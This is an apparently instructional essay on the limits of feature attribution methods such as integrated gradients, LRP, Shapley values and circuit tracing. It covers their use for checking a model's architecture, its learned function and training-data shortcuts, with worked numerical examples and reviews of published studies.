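At *x* = 3 the hidden units output 3 and 0, and at *x* = −3 they output 0 and 3, so the result is *x* either way. The two networks differ in depth, in the number of units and in whether they contain anything nonlinear. But the slope is 1 for both, and with a baseline of 0, integrated gradients give both a score of 3 at *x* = 3. (At exactly *x* = 0, where a ReLU has no well-defined slope, software may report a gradient of 0 for the second network, but a single point makes no difference to the integral.)

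Sundararajan and colleagues proposed the axiom of implementation invariance, which requires models that compute the same function to receive the same attributions. Gradients satisfy the axiom because, by the chain rule, the slopes along the paths through the hidden units combine into the slope of the whole function, whatever those units are. Integrated gradients also satisfy it, since they use only these gradients from the model. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, add that SHAP and LIME do not depend on the implementation either, since both use only the model's outputs.

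The axiom is reasonable because a network often has more weights than it needs, so many settings of the weights compute the same function, and training may arrive at any of them. The credit for a prediction should not depend on which setting training reaches. But a method that ignores the implementation by design cannot check it. Even with both networks' scores for every possible input, an inspector could not tell which one had the hidden layer.

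### Scores that depend on the wiring

LRP does depend on the implementation, and so does DeepLIFT, a related method that compares each unit's activation with its activation at a baseline and passes the differences back to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this with two networks:

$$f = \text{relu}\big(\text{relu}(x_1) - 1 - \text{relu}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \text{relu}\big(\text{relu}(x_1 - 1) - \text{relu}(x_2)\big)$$

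Both networks return zero when $x_1$ is below 1 and reduce to the same expression when it is above 1. At (3, 1), both output 1, and integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) gives both scores of 1.5 and −0.5.

DeepLIFT gives 1.5 and −0.5 for *f* but 2 and −1 for *g*. In *f*, the input to the final unit rises from −1 at the baseline to 1, while its output rises only from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT halves the two features' contributions of 3 and −1. In *g*, an earlier unit subtracts the 1, so the contributions reaching the final unit are 2 and −1, which DeepLIFT leaves unchanged.

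This dependence cannot be used to check the architecture, because nobody can say which scores the right architecture should produce. Neither 1.5 nor 2 indicates a fault. The scores also respond to differences that no engineer would call structural. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which shift and rescale the values from a neighbouring layer. After training, the shift and scale are constants, and software can merge them into the neighbouring layer's weights without changing any output. Merging does change the LRP scores, which is why Pahde and colleagues recommend it. They found that it generally improved explanations in the architectures they tested, though the size of the improvement depended on how they measured quality. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) mentions replacing the layer with a small convolution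 instead. Different LRP scores might therefore come from a different architecture, a routine rewriting of the same one, or a different choice of LRP rules.

Guided Backpropagation can be plainly wrong about a model's structure. For the network *f*, it gives $x_2$ a score of zero at every input, because the signal reaching the unit for $x_2$ is always negative and the method discards it. An inspector would conclude that the network ignores $x_2$, although for any fixed $x_1$ above 1 the output falls as $x_2$ rises from zero.

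In any case, anyone who can run LRP has the network's layers at hand and can read the architecture directly.

### Plausible maps from untrained networks

Architecture also makes attribution maps look more informative than they are. Adebayo and colleagues analysed an untrained network with one convolutional layer. The network slides a single 3 × 3 filter with random weights across an image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. Its gradient map still traces the edges of the objects in the image.

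The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights for whichever of the nine surrounding units are switched on. Within a uniform region all nine units are on or all are off, so every pixel gets the same value. At an edge only some are on, so the sum changes. Adebayo and colleagues cautiously suggest that a similar principle may apply to networks with many layers.

An attribution map might provide a little information about the assumptions built into a network's architecture. But the outline of a bird in the map could come from the convolutions alone, so it does not show that the network is suitable for recognising birds. An edge detector, which involves no network, produces a similar picture.

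### A product and an average with the same scores

The form of the learned function should be easier to check, since attribution methods do depend on the function. Suppose a machine press must start only if the operator holds down two buttons, which keeps both hands out of the way. A controller that computes $x_1x_2$, where each input is 1 if its button is pressed and 0 if it is released, meets this requirement. A controller that computes $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ does not, because pressing one button produces half the full signal.

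An inspector examines the case where both buttons are pressed, with both released as the baseline. For the product, pressing the first button leaves the output at 0 and pressing the second raises it by 1, so averaging over the two orders gives each button a Shapley value of 1/2. For the average, each button adds 1/2 whether it is pressed first or second, so the Shapley values are the same. Integrated gradients also assign 1/2 to each button for both functions. Along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the product's slope with respect to $x_1$ equals $x_2$, which rises from 0 to 1 and averages 1/2, while the average's slope is 1/2 throughout.

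| | $x_1x_2$ | $(x_1+x_2)/2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Output at (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Integrated gradients | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Gradient at (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Output at (1, 0) | 0 | 1/2 |

The plain gradient does distinguish these two functions. But at (1, 1), the product has the same gradient and output as $x_1 + x_2 - 1$, which contains no interaction.

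Zhang and colleagues write that Shapley values capture interactions between features, and the joint effect of the two buttons does enter the scores. But the formula divides that effect equally between the buttons, which gives the same scores as two separate effects of 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that their work does not address interactions or the logic of the network.

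### Gradients at every input

Applying an attribution method to every input can reveal more about a model than applying it to one. If two neural networks have the same gradient at every input, their outputs can differ only by a constant, so a complete set of gradients would distinguish the product from the average. A complete set of integrated gradients with a fixed baseline would too, because the scores at each input add up to the difference between the model's output for that input and its output for the baseline. The scores therefore determine the whole function except for the baseline output.

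The argument is correct, but its conclusion depends little on attribution. Anyone can obtain the sum of the scores by running the model on the input and on the baseline and subtracting. A complete set of scores determines the function because it contains a complete record of the outputs, and no inspector has such a record for a large network. A ReLU network is linear within each of a great many regions, each with its own gradient, and a defect can be in a region that nobody has sampled. Even a complete record would not identify the architecture, since *x* and relu(*x*) − relu(−*x*) have the same gradients.

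Gradients do have a practical advantage because a single backward pass gives the slope for every feature. Measuring a thousand slopes by changing one feature at a time would take about a thousand runs.

Comparing scores across inputs can also reveal an interaction. For the product $x_1 x_2$, moving from (1, 1) to (1, 0) changes only $x_2$, but the integrated-gradients score of $x_1$ drops from 1/2 to 0. In a function without interactions, the score of $x_1$ depends only on $x_1$. A change in that score when $x_1$ stays fixed therefore proves an interaction, but finding no change at a few inputs does not rule out interactions elsewhere.

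### Interaction scores

A more direct approach is to score pairs of features. The simplest interaction score uses four outputs:

$$v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

For the product this is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and for the average it is 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 0 = 0. For the rent model, comparing three-room and four-room flats at 1 km and 3 km gives 15 − 11 − 12 + 8 = 0. The result is 0 for any weighted sum. The calculation does not use real rents, so it cannot show whether a result of 0 is a defect in the rent model.

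Zhang and colleagues list two methods that generalise the idea, the Shapley–Taylor interaction index and Integrated Hessians. With only two features, the Shapley–Taylor score for the pair is the difference above. With more, it averages that difference over the sets of other features that may already be present. Integrated Hessians applies integrated gradients twice. For the product, the first application gives $x_1$ a score of $x_1x_2/2$. The second splits that score, giving a quarter of the output to $x_1$ alone and a quarter to its interaction with $x_2$. The same happens for $x_2$, so half of the output counts as interaction. The Shapley–Taylor index counts all of it as interaction. For the average, both methods correctly give an interaction of zero.

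Scoring pairs moves the original problem up one level. Consider the functions

$$x_1x_2x_3 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3)$$

at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros. In both, the Shapley–Taylor index for pairs gives each pair 1/3 and each single feature nothing. Yet at (1, 1, 0) one function outputs 0 and the other 1/3. Scores for triples would separate them, but the number of scores grows quickly. An image of 224 × 224 pixels already has about 1.26 billion pairs. Interaction scores are most useful when an engineer has a few particular pairs in mind.

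### Attribution to internal components

Component attribution scores a model's internal components. In the two-unit network for $f(x) = x$, switching off the first hidden unit at $x = 3$ changes the output from 3 to 0, while switching off the second changes nothing. The single-weight network has no hidden units to switch off. In a larger network, such scores can suggest that a layer contributes little and that a smaller architecture might be enough. They show which of the known components matter for an output, but the list of components has to come from the model's code.

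Researchers often assemble the important components and connections into a circuit, a subnetwork that accounts for one behaviour. A circuit would be far better evidence about structure than a list of input scores if different analysts found the same one. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested whether they would, using GPT-2 small, an early language model. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Mahale varied seven choices an analyst can make, such as how to disable a connection and how to measure the effect. About half of the 15,840 combinations yielded a circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared 4 per cent of their connections.

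A fixed rule then converted each circuit into a statement about which layers produce the behaviour and how many of the model's components are involved. The statements differed for 73 per cent of pairs. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common placed it in the late layers.

The study weights every surviving combination equally, whereas real auditors would tend to keep the software's default settings, so the 73 per cent is not the probability that two auditors would disagree. Much of the disagreement is about the circuits' size. Among circuits with equal numbers of connections, statements about location alone differed for 27 per cent of pairs, compared with 38 per cent for random circuits. The circuits therefore carry some information about where a behaviour arises, at least in this one small model and task.

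Better estimation could remove part of the disagreement. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) presents a method that reduces the variation caused by drawing a new sample of prompts, but reports that rephrasing the prompts can still produce substantially different circuits. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) distinguishes such instability from non-identifiability, in which even unlimited data would not single out one circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) provides evidence of non-identifiability from an exhaustive search of small networks trained on Boolean functions, which found several circuits that each reproduced a network without error.

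### Attribution graphs for language models

In 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, published a more ambitious form of component attribution. Language models of the usual kind alternate attention layers, which move information between words, with blocks of neurons called multilayer perceptrons. A single neuron often responds to many unrelated concepts, so Ameisen and colleagues do not use neurons as their units. Their method has four steps:

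1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, a substitute that imitates the neuron blocks using a much larger number of units, few of which are active at once. These units are called features, but they are internal to the substitute and are not parts of the input.
2. Put the transcoder in place of the neuron blocks. The result is the replacement model.
3. For one prompt, hold the attention patterns fixed and add a correction wherever the transcoder's output is off, so that the final output matches the original exactly.
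4. Draw an arrow from each active unit to each later unit it affects. The arrow's value is the activation of the source times the weight that connects it to the target, just as one multiplies coefficients by values in a linear model. Then remove the unimportant units and arrows.

The resulting attribution graph can show intermediate steps that input scores cannot. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, who came from five organisations and reproduced the method, describe the graph of a small model, Gemma-2 2B, for the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". One path goes from Dallas through units for Texas to units for the answer, Austin. Others go straight from Dallas to Austin. A high input score for "Dallas" would be compatible with either route.

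The main weakness is that the graph describes the replacement model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that it explains the original only if the replacement is faithful. Without the corrections in step 3, the replacement using the largest transcoder for an 18-layer model predicted the same next word, or part of a word, as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues left out the prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident, so this was a hard test. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7 per cent for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, on the study's own prompts. The figures come from different models and kinds of prompt, so neither is a general rate. With the corrections, agreement is perfect but, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes, only for the given input.

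Matching outputs also don't show that the two models use the same mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by disabling units and comparing the effects with the graph's predictions. For effects of one unit on another, the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.72. When they disturbed the original model and the corrected replacement model in the same way, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but increasingly different in later layers. *DifFRACT* (2026), which adapts the method to image generators, reports median rank correlations between 0.57 and 0.69 with the effects of disabling units in the original model.

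The graphs omit some parts of the model's structure. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model completes it with "Sally". The graph shows that "Sally" came from the earlier mention, but not why the model attended to it, because the method holds attention fixed. The transcoder can also simplify the connections between units. For a prompt about Copenhagen, separate transcoders for each layer showed a long chain of Copenhagen units activating one another, but the cross-layer transcoder collapsed this chain into the first layer.

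The graphs are also local. Lindsey and colleagues call them "execution traces" because a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds any two numbers. For addition, the graphs contain units that work like entries in a lookup table, while other research found evidence that models represent numbers as a helix and use trigonometric operations. An inspector who relied on the graph could misjudge the form of the function even if every individual sum were correct.

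The choice of units may be partly arbitrary. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 publicly available transcoders and found that some units closely match a single neuron of the original model. In a transcoder with 32,000 units, about 94 per cent of the neuron-like units reappeared in another training run, compared with roughly 9 per cent of the rest. The neuron-like units were also the ones whose slopes matched those of the original layer. They conclude that only neuron-like units have a stable counterpart in the original, which is slightly too strong, because more than half of the units that reappeared in their largest transcoder were not neuron-like. Still, much of what a graph shows may depend on the random numbers used to train the transcoder.

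Ameisen and colleagues treat their graphs as hypotheses to test by experiment, which is the right way to use them. A rank correlation of 0.72 is encouraging for generating hypotheses, but it doesn't measure how often the graphs would miss a structural defect or falsely indicate one.

### Comparing architectures directly

Researchers sometimes use attribution to compare architectures. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) examines several designs for a neural network that plans delivery routes. Disturbing the location with the highest attribution score changed the network's decision in 47 to 52 per cent of steps. It also changed the probability of the chosen step more in graph-based designs than in one based on attention alone. This suggests that the graph-based designs depend more on single locations, but it does not show which design plans shorter routes. Three attribution methods did almost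 equally well on this test while highlighting different kinds of inputs.

An engineer has simpler tests of structure than feature attribution. Software can compare the model's layers and their sizes with the specification, and any mismatch is a fault. To find out whether the specified architecture suits the task, the engineer can train each candidate architecture on the same data and compare their errors on examples held back from training.

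For rents, the candidates could be the weighted sum and a version with an added term for rooms times distance. Suppose the extra term lowers the squared error on 400 held-back flats by 0.6 on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 4 across flats. The standard error is then 4/√400 = 0.2, and the improvement is three times that. If the two versions were equally good, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about three times in a thousand, which is the kind of error rate that verification requires. For neural networks, the engineer should also repeat the training from several random starting points, because random variation between runs can be larger than the difference between two architectures.

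The same comparison shows whether a component is worth keeping, if the engineer retrains the model without it. Switching the component off in the trained model can exaggerate its importance, because the other components adapted to it during training.

Artificial data can reveal what an architecture cannot learn. For example, if the target is the product $x_1x_2$ at the four combinations of 0 and 1, the best-fitting weighted sum with a constant is $x_1/2 + x_2/2 - 1/4$, which is off by 1/4 at all four points. More training cannot reduce that error, so the architecture must be the cause.

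To check a requirement on the form of the function, the engineer needs to query the model. For the press, a complete test takes four runs, one for each combination of buttons. When there are too many inputs to try, the engineer can sometimes build the requirement into the architecture instead. For example, if the rent model is a weighted sum and the software forces the weight for distance to be zero or negative, the predicted rent cannot rise with distance for any flat.

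## Checking the training data for shortcuts and wrong labels

A model with a suitable structure can still learn the wrong thing if its training data contains shortcuts or wrong labels. Testing on held-out examples often doesn't reveal a shortcut, because those examples usually come from the same collection as the training data and contain the same signal. Attribution maps have had their best-known successes in finding problems with training data.

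### Snow and a watermark

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, where they trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They picked 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted a wolf whenever there was snow or a light area at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose. For a husky that the classifier mistook for a wolf, LIME highlighted the snow.

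The researchers showed ten predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Before seeing the explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned the snow. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. These results are encouraging, but they don't include error rates. The students didn't see a sound classifier, so we don't know how many would have rejected one. They also answered the same questions twice, so some may have thought of the snow just from looking at the photographs again.

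Another experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues is better evidence, because nobody had planted the shortcuts. A classifier trained on newsgroup posts got 94 per cent of the held-back posts right, but only 57.3 per cent of a separate set of documents about religion. Online workers with no expertise in machine learning looked at the explanations and marked words for deletion. After three rounds of deleting words and retraining, the classifiers did much better on the separate documents, which the workers had never seen. The workers had no list of misleading words, but any reader can judge whether a word is relevant to a topic, which is much harder to do with a pixel.

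Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, describe a shortcut in images that nobody had planted either. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. They examined a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of an image statistically and passes the summary to a linear model. It was trained on images from PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 images. The classifier recognised horses about as well as a deep neural network, with an average precision of 80 per cent against 82.

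The LRP maps for the network highlighted the horse and rider. For the Fisher vector classifier, the highest scores on some horse images were on a copyright watermark in the bottom left corner. About a fifth of the horse images had one, and nobody had noticed for almost a decade. When the researchers erased the watermark from a horse image, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted it onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier predicted a horse.

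The maps led the researchers to suspect that the model was using a watermark to recognise horses, and the edited images confirmed it. This shortcut was relatively easy to spot because it was common, visible and obviously not part of a horse. An inspector would need maps for only 14 horse images to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one watermark. For a shortcut that appears in one image in a hundred, the inspector would need maps for 299 images to have the same chance.

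### Grouping similar maps

Looking through hundreds of maps is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed a method called spectral relevance analysis, which groups them automatically. It has four main steps:

1. Compute an LRP map for every image of interest, for example all the horses.
2. Shrink the maps to the same size and shape.
3. Divide the maps into clusters according to their similarity.
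4. Work out how many clusters are clearly separate, and show those to a person.

The third and fourth steps use spectral clustering, which treats the maps as points joined by links, each weighted by the similarity of the two maps it joins. The software puts these weights into a matrix called the Laplacian. Each diagonal entry is one map's total similarity to the others, and every other entry is the negative of the similarity between two maps.

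Suppose two maps highlight a horse and two highlight a watermark. The similarity is 1 within each pair and 0 between the pairs. The eigenvalues of the Laplacian are then 0, 0, 2 and 2, with one zero for each separate group. If one horse map has a similarity of 0.1 to one watermark map, the eigenvalues become roughly 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1. The large gap after the second eigenvalue still indicates two clusters.

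The analysis grouped the maps for the Fisher vector classifier's horse images into four clusters. The maps in one cluster highlighted a horse and rider, and those in another highlighted hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. In the other two clusters, the maps highlighted the watermark, with portrait images in one cluster and landscape images in the other. The watermark maps probably formed clear clusters because the watermark stays in nearly the same place, while horses can be anywhere in the picture.

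Clustering the maps revealed the watermark, which the researchers already knew about from individual maps, and a new shortcut in the deep neural network. The network needed square images, so the software had filled the space at the borders by repeating the outermost pixels. In pictures of aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly affected the output. The researchers had missed this shortcut when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by eye.

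Clustering can therefore find a shortcut that nobody suspected. A person still has to judge whether a cluster represents a shortcut, and people may disagree about whether a classifier should use hurdles to recognise horses. Clustering may also miss a shortcut that moves around the image or covers all of it, since the maps would then have no bright spot in common. Two discoveries in one collection don't show what fraction of shortcuts the method misses.

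### Birds on sky and dogs on bamboo

Researchers can plant a shortcut to measure how well attribution detects it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo and three co-authors pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a convolutional network to tell the birds from the dogs. When shown the backgrounds alone, the network classified 97 per cent of them correctly.

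The researchers used SSIM to compare the maps from 15 methods with two ideal maps, or masks. The plain mask gives every background pixel the same high score and every animal pixel zero. The weighted mask multiplies the plain one by the map that the same method produces for the background alone. These are the average results for six of the methods:

| Method | SSIM with plain mask | SSIM with weighted mask |
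|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| SmoothGrad squared | 0.063 | 0.89 |
| VarGrad | 0.075 | 0.98 |

The last two methods are variants of SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients for many noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad squared takes the square of that average, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients. The researchers conclude that the methods identify the background, but SmoothGrad squared and VarGrad have by far the lowest similarity to the plain mask and the highest to the weighted one.

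Squaring may explain this. If one pixel has an average gradient of 0.8 and its neighbour 0.1, the first score is 8 times the second before squaring and 64 times after. The result is a mostly black map with a few bright dots, very unlike an evenly bright background. It resembles the weighted mask because that mask comes from the same method and is also mostly black.

The weighted mask is a lenient standard. A method does well on it if it gives the background the same attribution scores with and without the animal. An edge detector would do that almost everywhere outside the animal's outline.

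The plain mask has a different weakness. It assumes the network ignores the animals completely. The 97 per cent accuracy shows that the background is enough for a correct prediction, but the network might use the animal as well. He, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran a more informative test in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*. They trained a network on aeroplanes in front of a coast and cats in a bedroom. It classified 90 per cent of the backgrounds correctly on their own, but only 58 per cent of the objects. When they swapped the backgrounds to make the two clues conflict, the predictions followed the background in about 65 per cent of cases and the object in the other 35.

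This network clearly used both the aeroplane and the sky behind it, with more weight on the sky. He et al. still used a background-only mask as the correct answer, reasoning that the background should dominate the highest scores. A combination of integrated gradients and SmoothGrad squared had an SSIM of 0.81 with the mask. Ordinary integrated gradients highlighted both the aeroplane and the sky and had an SSIM of only 0.25, although it may have shown more accurately what the network used.

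The ranking is also almost the reverse of the earlier one. Of the 15 methods, integrated gradients had the highest similarity to the plain mask with the birds and dogs, and SmoothGrad squared had the lowest. An inspector who chose a method because it did well on one planted shortcut would have little reason to expect it to do well on another.

### Wrong labels

A wrong label doesn't alter the image, so it can affect the map only by changing the model's weights. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* flipped the labels of 10 per cent of the training images of birds and dogs. The resulting model's accuracy on test images was 88 per cent, compared with 94 per cent for a model trained on clean labels. The paper then compared two maps for the same training image, one from a model trained with the image's correct label and one from a model trained with the wrong label. The SSIM between the two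 maps was between 0.73 and 0.99 for all the methods, and the paper concluded that attribution might be ineffective for finding wrong labels.

That conclusion is probably right, but the SSIM values are weak evidence for it. In another experiment, the same researchers computed maps for pictures of clothing, using one network trained on clothing and another trained on handwritten digits. The two networks' gradient maps had an SSIM of 0.70, even though their rankings of the pixels were almost uncorrelated.

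A stronger reason to doubt that maps can find wrong labels is that the attribution formulas don't use the recorded label. A map that highlights a dog's ears could belong to an image labelled "dog" or one labelled "bird". An inspector also has only one map for each image, and no map from a correctly labelled dataset to compare it with.

A simple alternative is to compare each label with the model's prediction and review the disagreements. This can miss wrong labels that a large network has memorised, because its predictions will agree with them. Data attribution can help here through self-influence, an estimate of how much training on an example changes the model's error on that example.

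Suppose the landlord association has five similar flats with rents of 10, 11, 9, 10 and 100, in hundreds of euros, and the 100 is a typing error for 10. The simplest model predicts the mean, 28, for every flat. With squared error, self-influence is proportional to the squared difference between the rent and the prediction. The squared differences are 324, 289, 361, 324 and 5,184, so the typing error has by far the highest self-influence. A luxury flat with a true rent of 10,000 euros would have the same self-influence, so someone has to check the flagged examples.

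An appendix to *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* reports a small trial of self-influence on 50 examples. Finding them required checking 11 per cent of the training set on average, with a standard error of almost 6 percentage points. An inspector checking images in random order would go through about half the set to reach any given one. The researchers say the method needs much more testing, but this rough result is still more useful than anything the maps provided.

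### A hospital tag, stripes and blur

In the experiment with birds and dogs, the researchers knew the shortcut in advance. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations help someone who doesn't know which shortcut to look for. They used knee X-rays, photographs of dogs, and hand X-rays that a network had to sort into five stages of development. They added one of three signals to the images of a single class: a hospital's tag, stripes or a blurred background.

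To check that a network relied on the signal, they defined a spurious score:

$$P\big(\hat{y}(x_c) = j \;\big|\; \hat{y}(x) \neq j\big)$$

Here *x* is an image without the signal, $x_c$ is the same image with the signal added, *ŷ* is the predicted class and *j* is the class that had the signal in training. The score is the probability that adding the signal changes the network's prediction to class *j*, given that it predicted another class without the signal. Adebayo and colleagues counted a network as defective if the score was above 0.85, and as sound if it was below 0.1 for every signal and every class.

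They then compared maps by SSIM in three ways:

- The known-signal measure compares a defective network's map for an image that contains the signal with an ideal map that highlights only the signal. A high value is good.
- The unknown-signal measure compares the maps of a defective and a sound network for an image without the signal. A high value is bad, because nothing in the map would then reveal the defect.
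- The false-alarm measure compares the maps of a sound and a defective network for an image that contains the signal. A high value is bad, because the sound network would then look defective. A variant compares the sound network's map with the ideal map.

The values for the hand X-rays were as follows.

| | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
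| Tag, known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, unknown signal | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag, false alarm (ideal map) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur, known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, unknown signal | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The fourth row makes attribution's apparent success in the first row less impressive. Maps from sound networks, which barely use the tag, resemble the ideal map nearly as closely as maps from defective networks do. For the dog photographs, the gradient maps of sound networks resembled the ideal map more closely (0.76) than those of defective networks did (0.71). An inspector who rejected every network whose map resembled the ideal one would reject many sound networks, though the averages don't show how many.

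SSIM may exaggerate the problem. The ideal map for a small tag is black almost everywhere, so any faint map will match it over most of the image, whether or not it highlights the tag. A better measure would be the share of the total attribution that falls on the tag.

For the blur, even the known-signal values are low. A pixel's score can at most indicate that the pixel matters, not that it matters because it is blurred, since blur is a relation between neighbouring pixels. Even if a map highlighted the whole background, the inspector couldn't tell whether the cause was the background's blur, its colour or the objects in it.

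### What two sound networks would score

Adebayo and colleagues' own numbers don't establish their conclusion that none of the methods reliably detects an unknown signal. Excluding Guided Backpropagation, the unknown-signal values for the tag lie between 0.32 and 0.42 across the three sets of images. By the paper's rule of thumb, values from 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak visual similarity. The defective and sound networks therefore produced rather different maps, as an inspector would hope.

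Whether the difference means anything depends on how similar the maps of two sound networks are. A value of 0.37 is a clear warning if two sound networks trained from different random starting points typically score 0.9, but if they also score 0.37, the shortcut has added nothing to the ordinary variation between training runs. The researchers trained five networks for each condition, so they could have made this comparison, but the paper doesn't report it. The SSIM of 0.70 for clothing pictures can't replace that comparison, because SSIM depends heavily on the images, and those are simple pictures on a black background.

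A better reason for the conclusion is that an inspector normally has one network and no sound version to compare it with, so the map would have to look wrong by itself. The formula for integrated gradients makes this unlikely. The study used a black image as the baseline. If the corner of an X-ray where the tag would have been is black, it matches the baseline and scores exactly zero, however strongly the network would react to a tag there.

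The SSIM values come from a small convolutional network and ResNet-50, a standard image network from the mid-2010s, and may not hold for newer models. The zero score for black pixels follows from the formula, so it applies to a network of any size or age. For a visible signal, Adebayo and colleagues recommend computing the map for an image that contains the suspected signal and for the class that the signal would favour, which requires already suspecting a particular signal. Consistent with these scores, participants in their study who hadn't been told about the signals didn't conclusively reject the defective models.

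### Concepts and similar training examples

The same study tested two alternatives to feature attribution. The first, TCAV, measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user defines with example images. To test for the tag, the user collects images with and without tags and records how a layer of the network responds to each. A linear classifier then finds the direction in that layer that best separates the two groups. If *h* is the layer's response, $f_k$ the score for class *k* and *v* the direction for the concept, the sensitivity is

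$$\nabla_h f_k(h) \cdot v$$

A positive value means that moving the response a little towards "tag" raises the score for the class.

TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the user tested for them, and it produced fewer false alarms than the maps did. It didn't detect the blur. When the researchers tested only medically relevant concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they found no significant difference between the defective and the sound networks. (A non-significant result doesn't prove that there was no difference, but it gives an inspector nothing to act on.)

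A user who doesn't suspect a particular shortcut could let software propose the concepts. One method, ACE, cuts images into segments and treats groups of similar segments as concepts. In a trial by Adebayo and colleagues, ACE isolated the tag in only 25 per cent of the images and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

The other alternative was to rank the training examples by their influence on a prediction. For a test image with the tag, a defective network's most influential training examples included more images with the tag, and an inspector looking at them might well notice what they had in common. The appendix to *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* reports a similar trial in which 91 per cent of the most influential examples had the planted background. It gives no figure for a random selection, so the 91 per cent is hard to interpret.

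This ranking also depends on starting with an image that contains the signal. One common summary of the ranking, the share of the most influential examples that belong to the test image's class, is misleading because it rises when the network relies on the shortcut. The tag appeared in only one class during training, so a network that matches tags to tags will retrieve examples from that class. This produces a high share, which is supposed to indicate a healthy model.

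### Inserting and removing a suspected shortcut

The spurious score was only a preliminary step in the 2022 study, but it is a better test for a shortcut than any of the explanations that the study evaluated. It changes the signal directly and counts what happens to the predictions. The edited pictures of the horse and the sports car were an informal version of the same test. A full version could go as follows:

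1. Name the suspected shortcut and the class it would favour. Ideas can come from attribution maps, clusters or influential training examples, and also from records of how the data was collected. Adebayo and colleagues cite a hip-fracture model that relied on the type of scanner, which would be an obvious suspect for anyone with the hospital's equipment list.
2. Set the requirement in advance, for example that adding the tag must not move more than 10 per cent of images into the favoured class.
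3. Add the signal to held-back images that lack it and that the model puts in other classes. Count how many move to the favoured class.
4. Add a harmless patch of the same size in the same place, such as a tag with different lettering, and count again.
5. Remove the signal from images that contain it and record how the output changes. For comparison, remove random regions of the same size.

The comparisons in the last two steps are necessary because any edit can disturb a model. He and colleagues tested a network that detects security flaws in program code. Deleting the 20 per cent of the code with the highest gradient scores lowered the network's output by 72 per cent, and choosing the code by integrated gradients gave almost the same result. Deleting a random 20 per cent lowered the output by 88 per cent.

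An inspector can calculate the error rates of this procedure. Suppose they add the tag to ten randomly chosen images and reject the model if at least five move to the favoured class. They would wrongly reject a sound model with a spurious score of 0.1 about 0.16 per cent of the time, and wrongly accept a defective model with a score of 0.85 about 0.14 per cent of the time.

A stricter limit requires more images. If the limit is 1 per cent, an inspector could test 300 images and accept the model only if none of them moves. A model exactly at the limit would pass about 5 per cent of the time. But a model with a true rate of 0.1 per cent would fail about 26 per cent of the time, so the inspector might want a larger sample and a rule that allows some images to move.

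Some signals are harder to edit than a tag. Removing the snow behind a wolf means replacing it with something else, and the model may react to the replacement. Swapping whole backgrounds, as He and colleagues did, partly avoids this, but a cat pasted onto a beach has unnatural edges. To test for a blur, the inspector can blur the backgrounds of sharp images without changing the animals.

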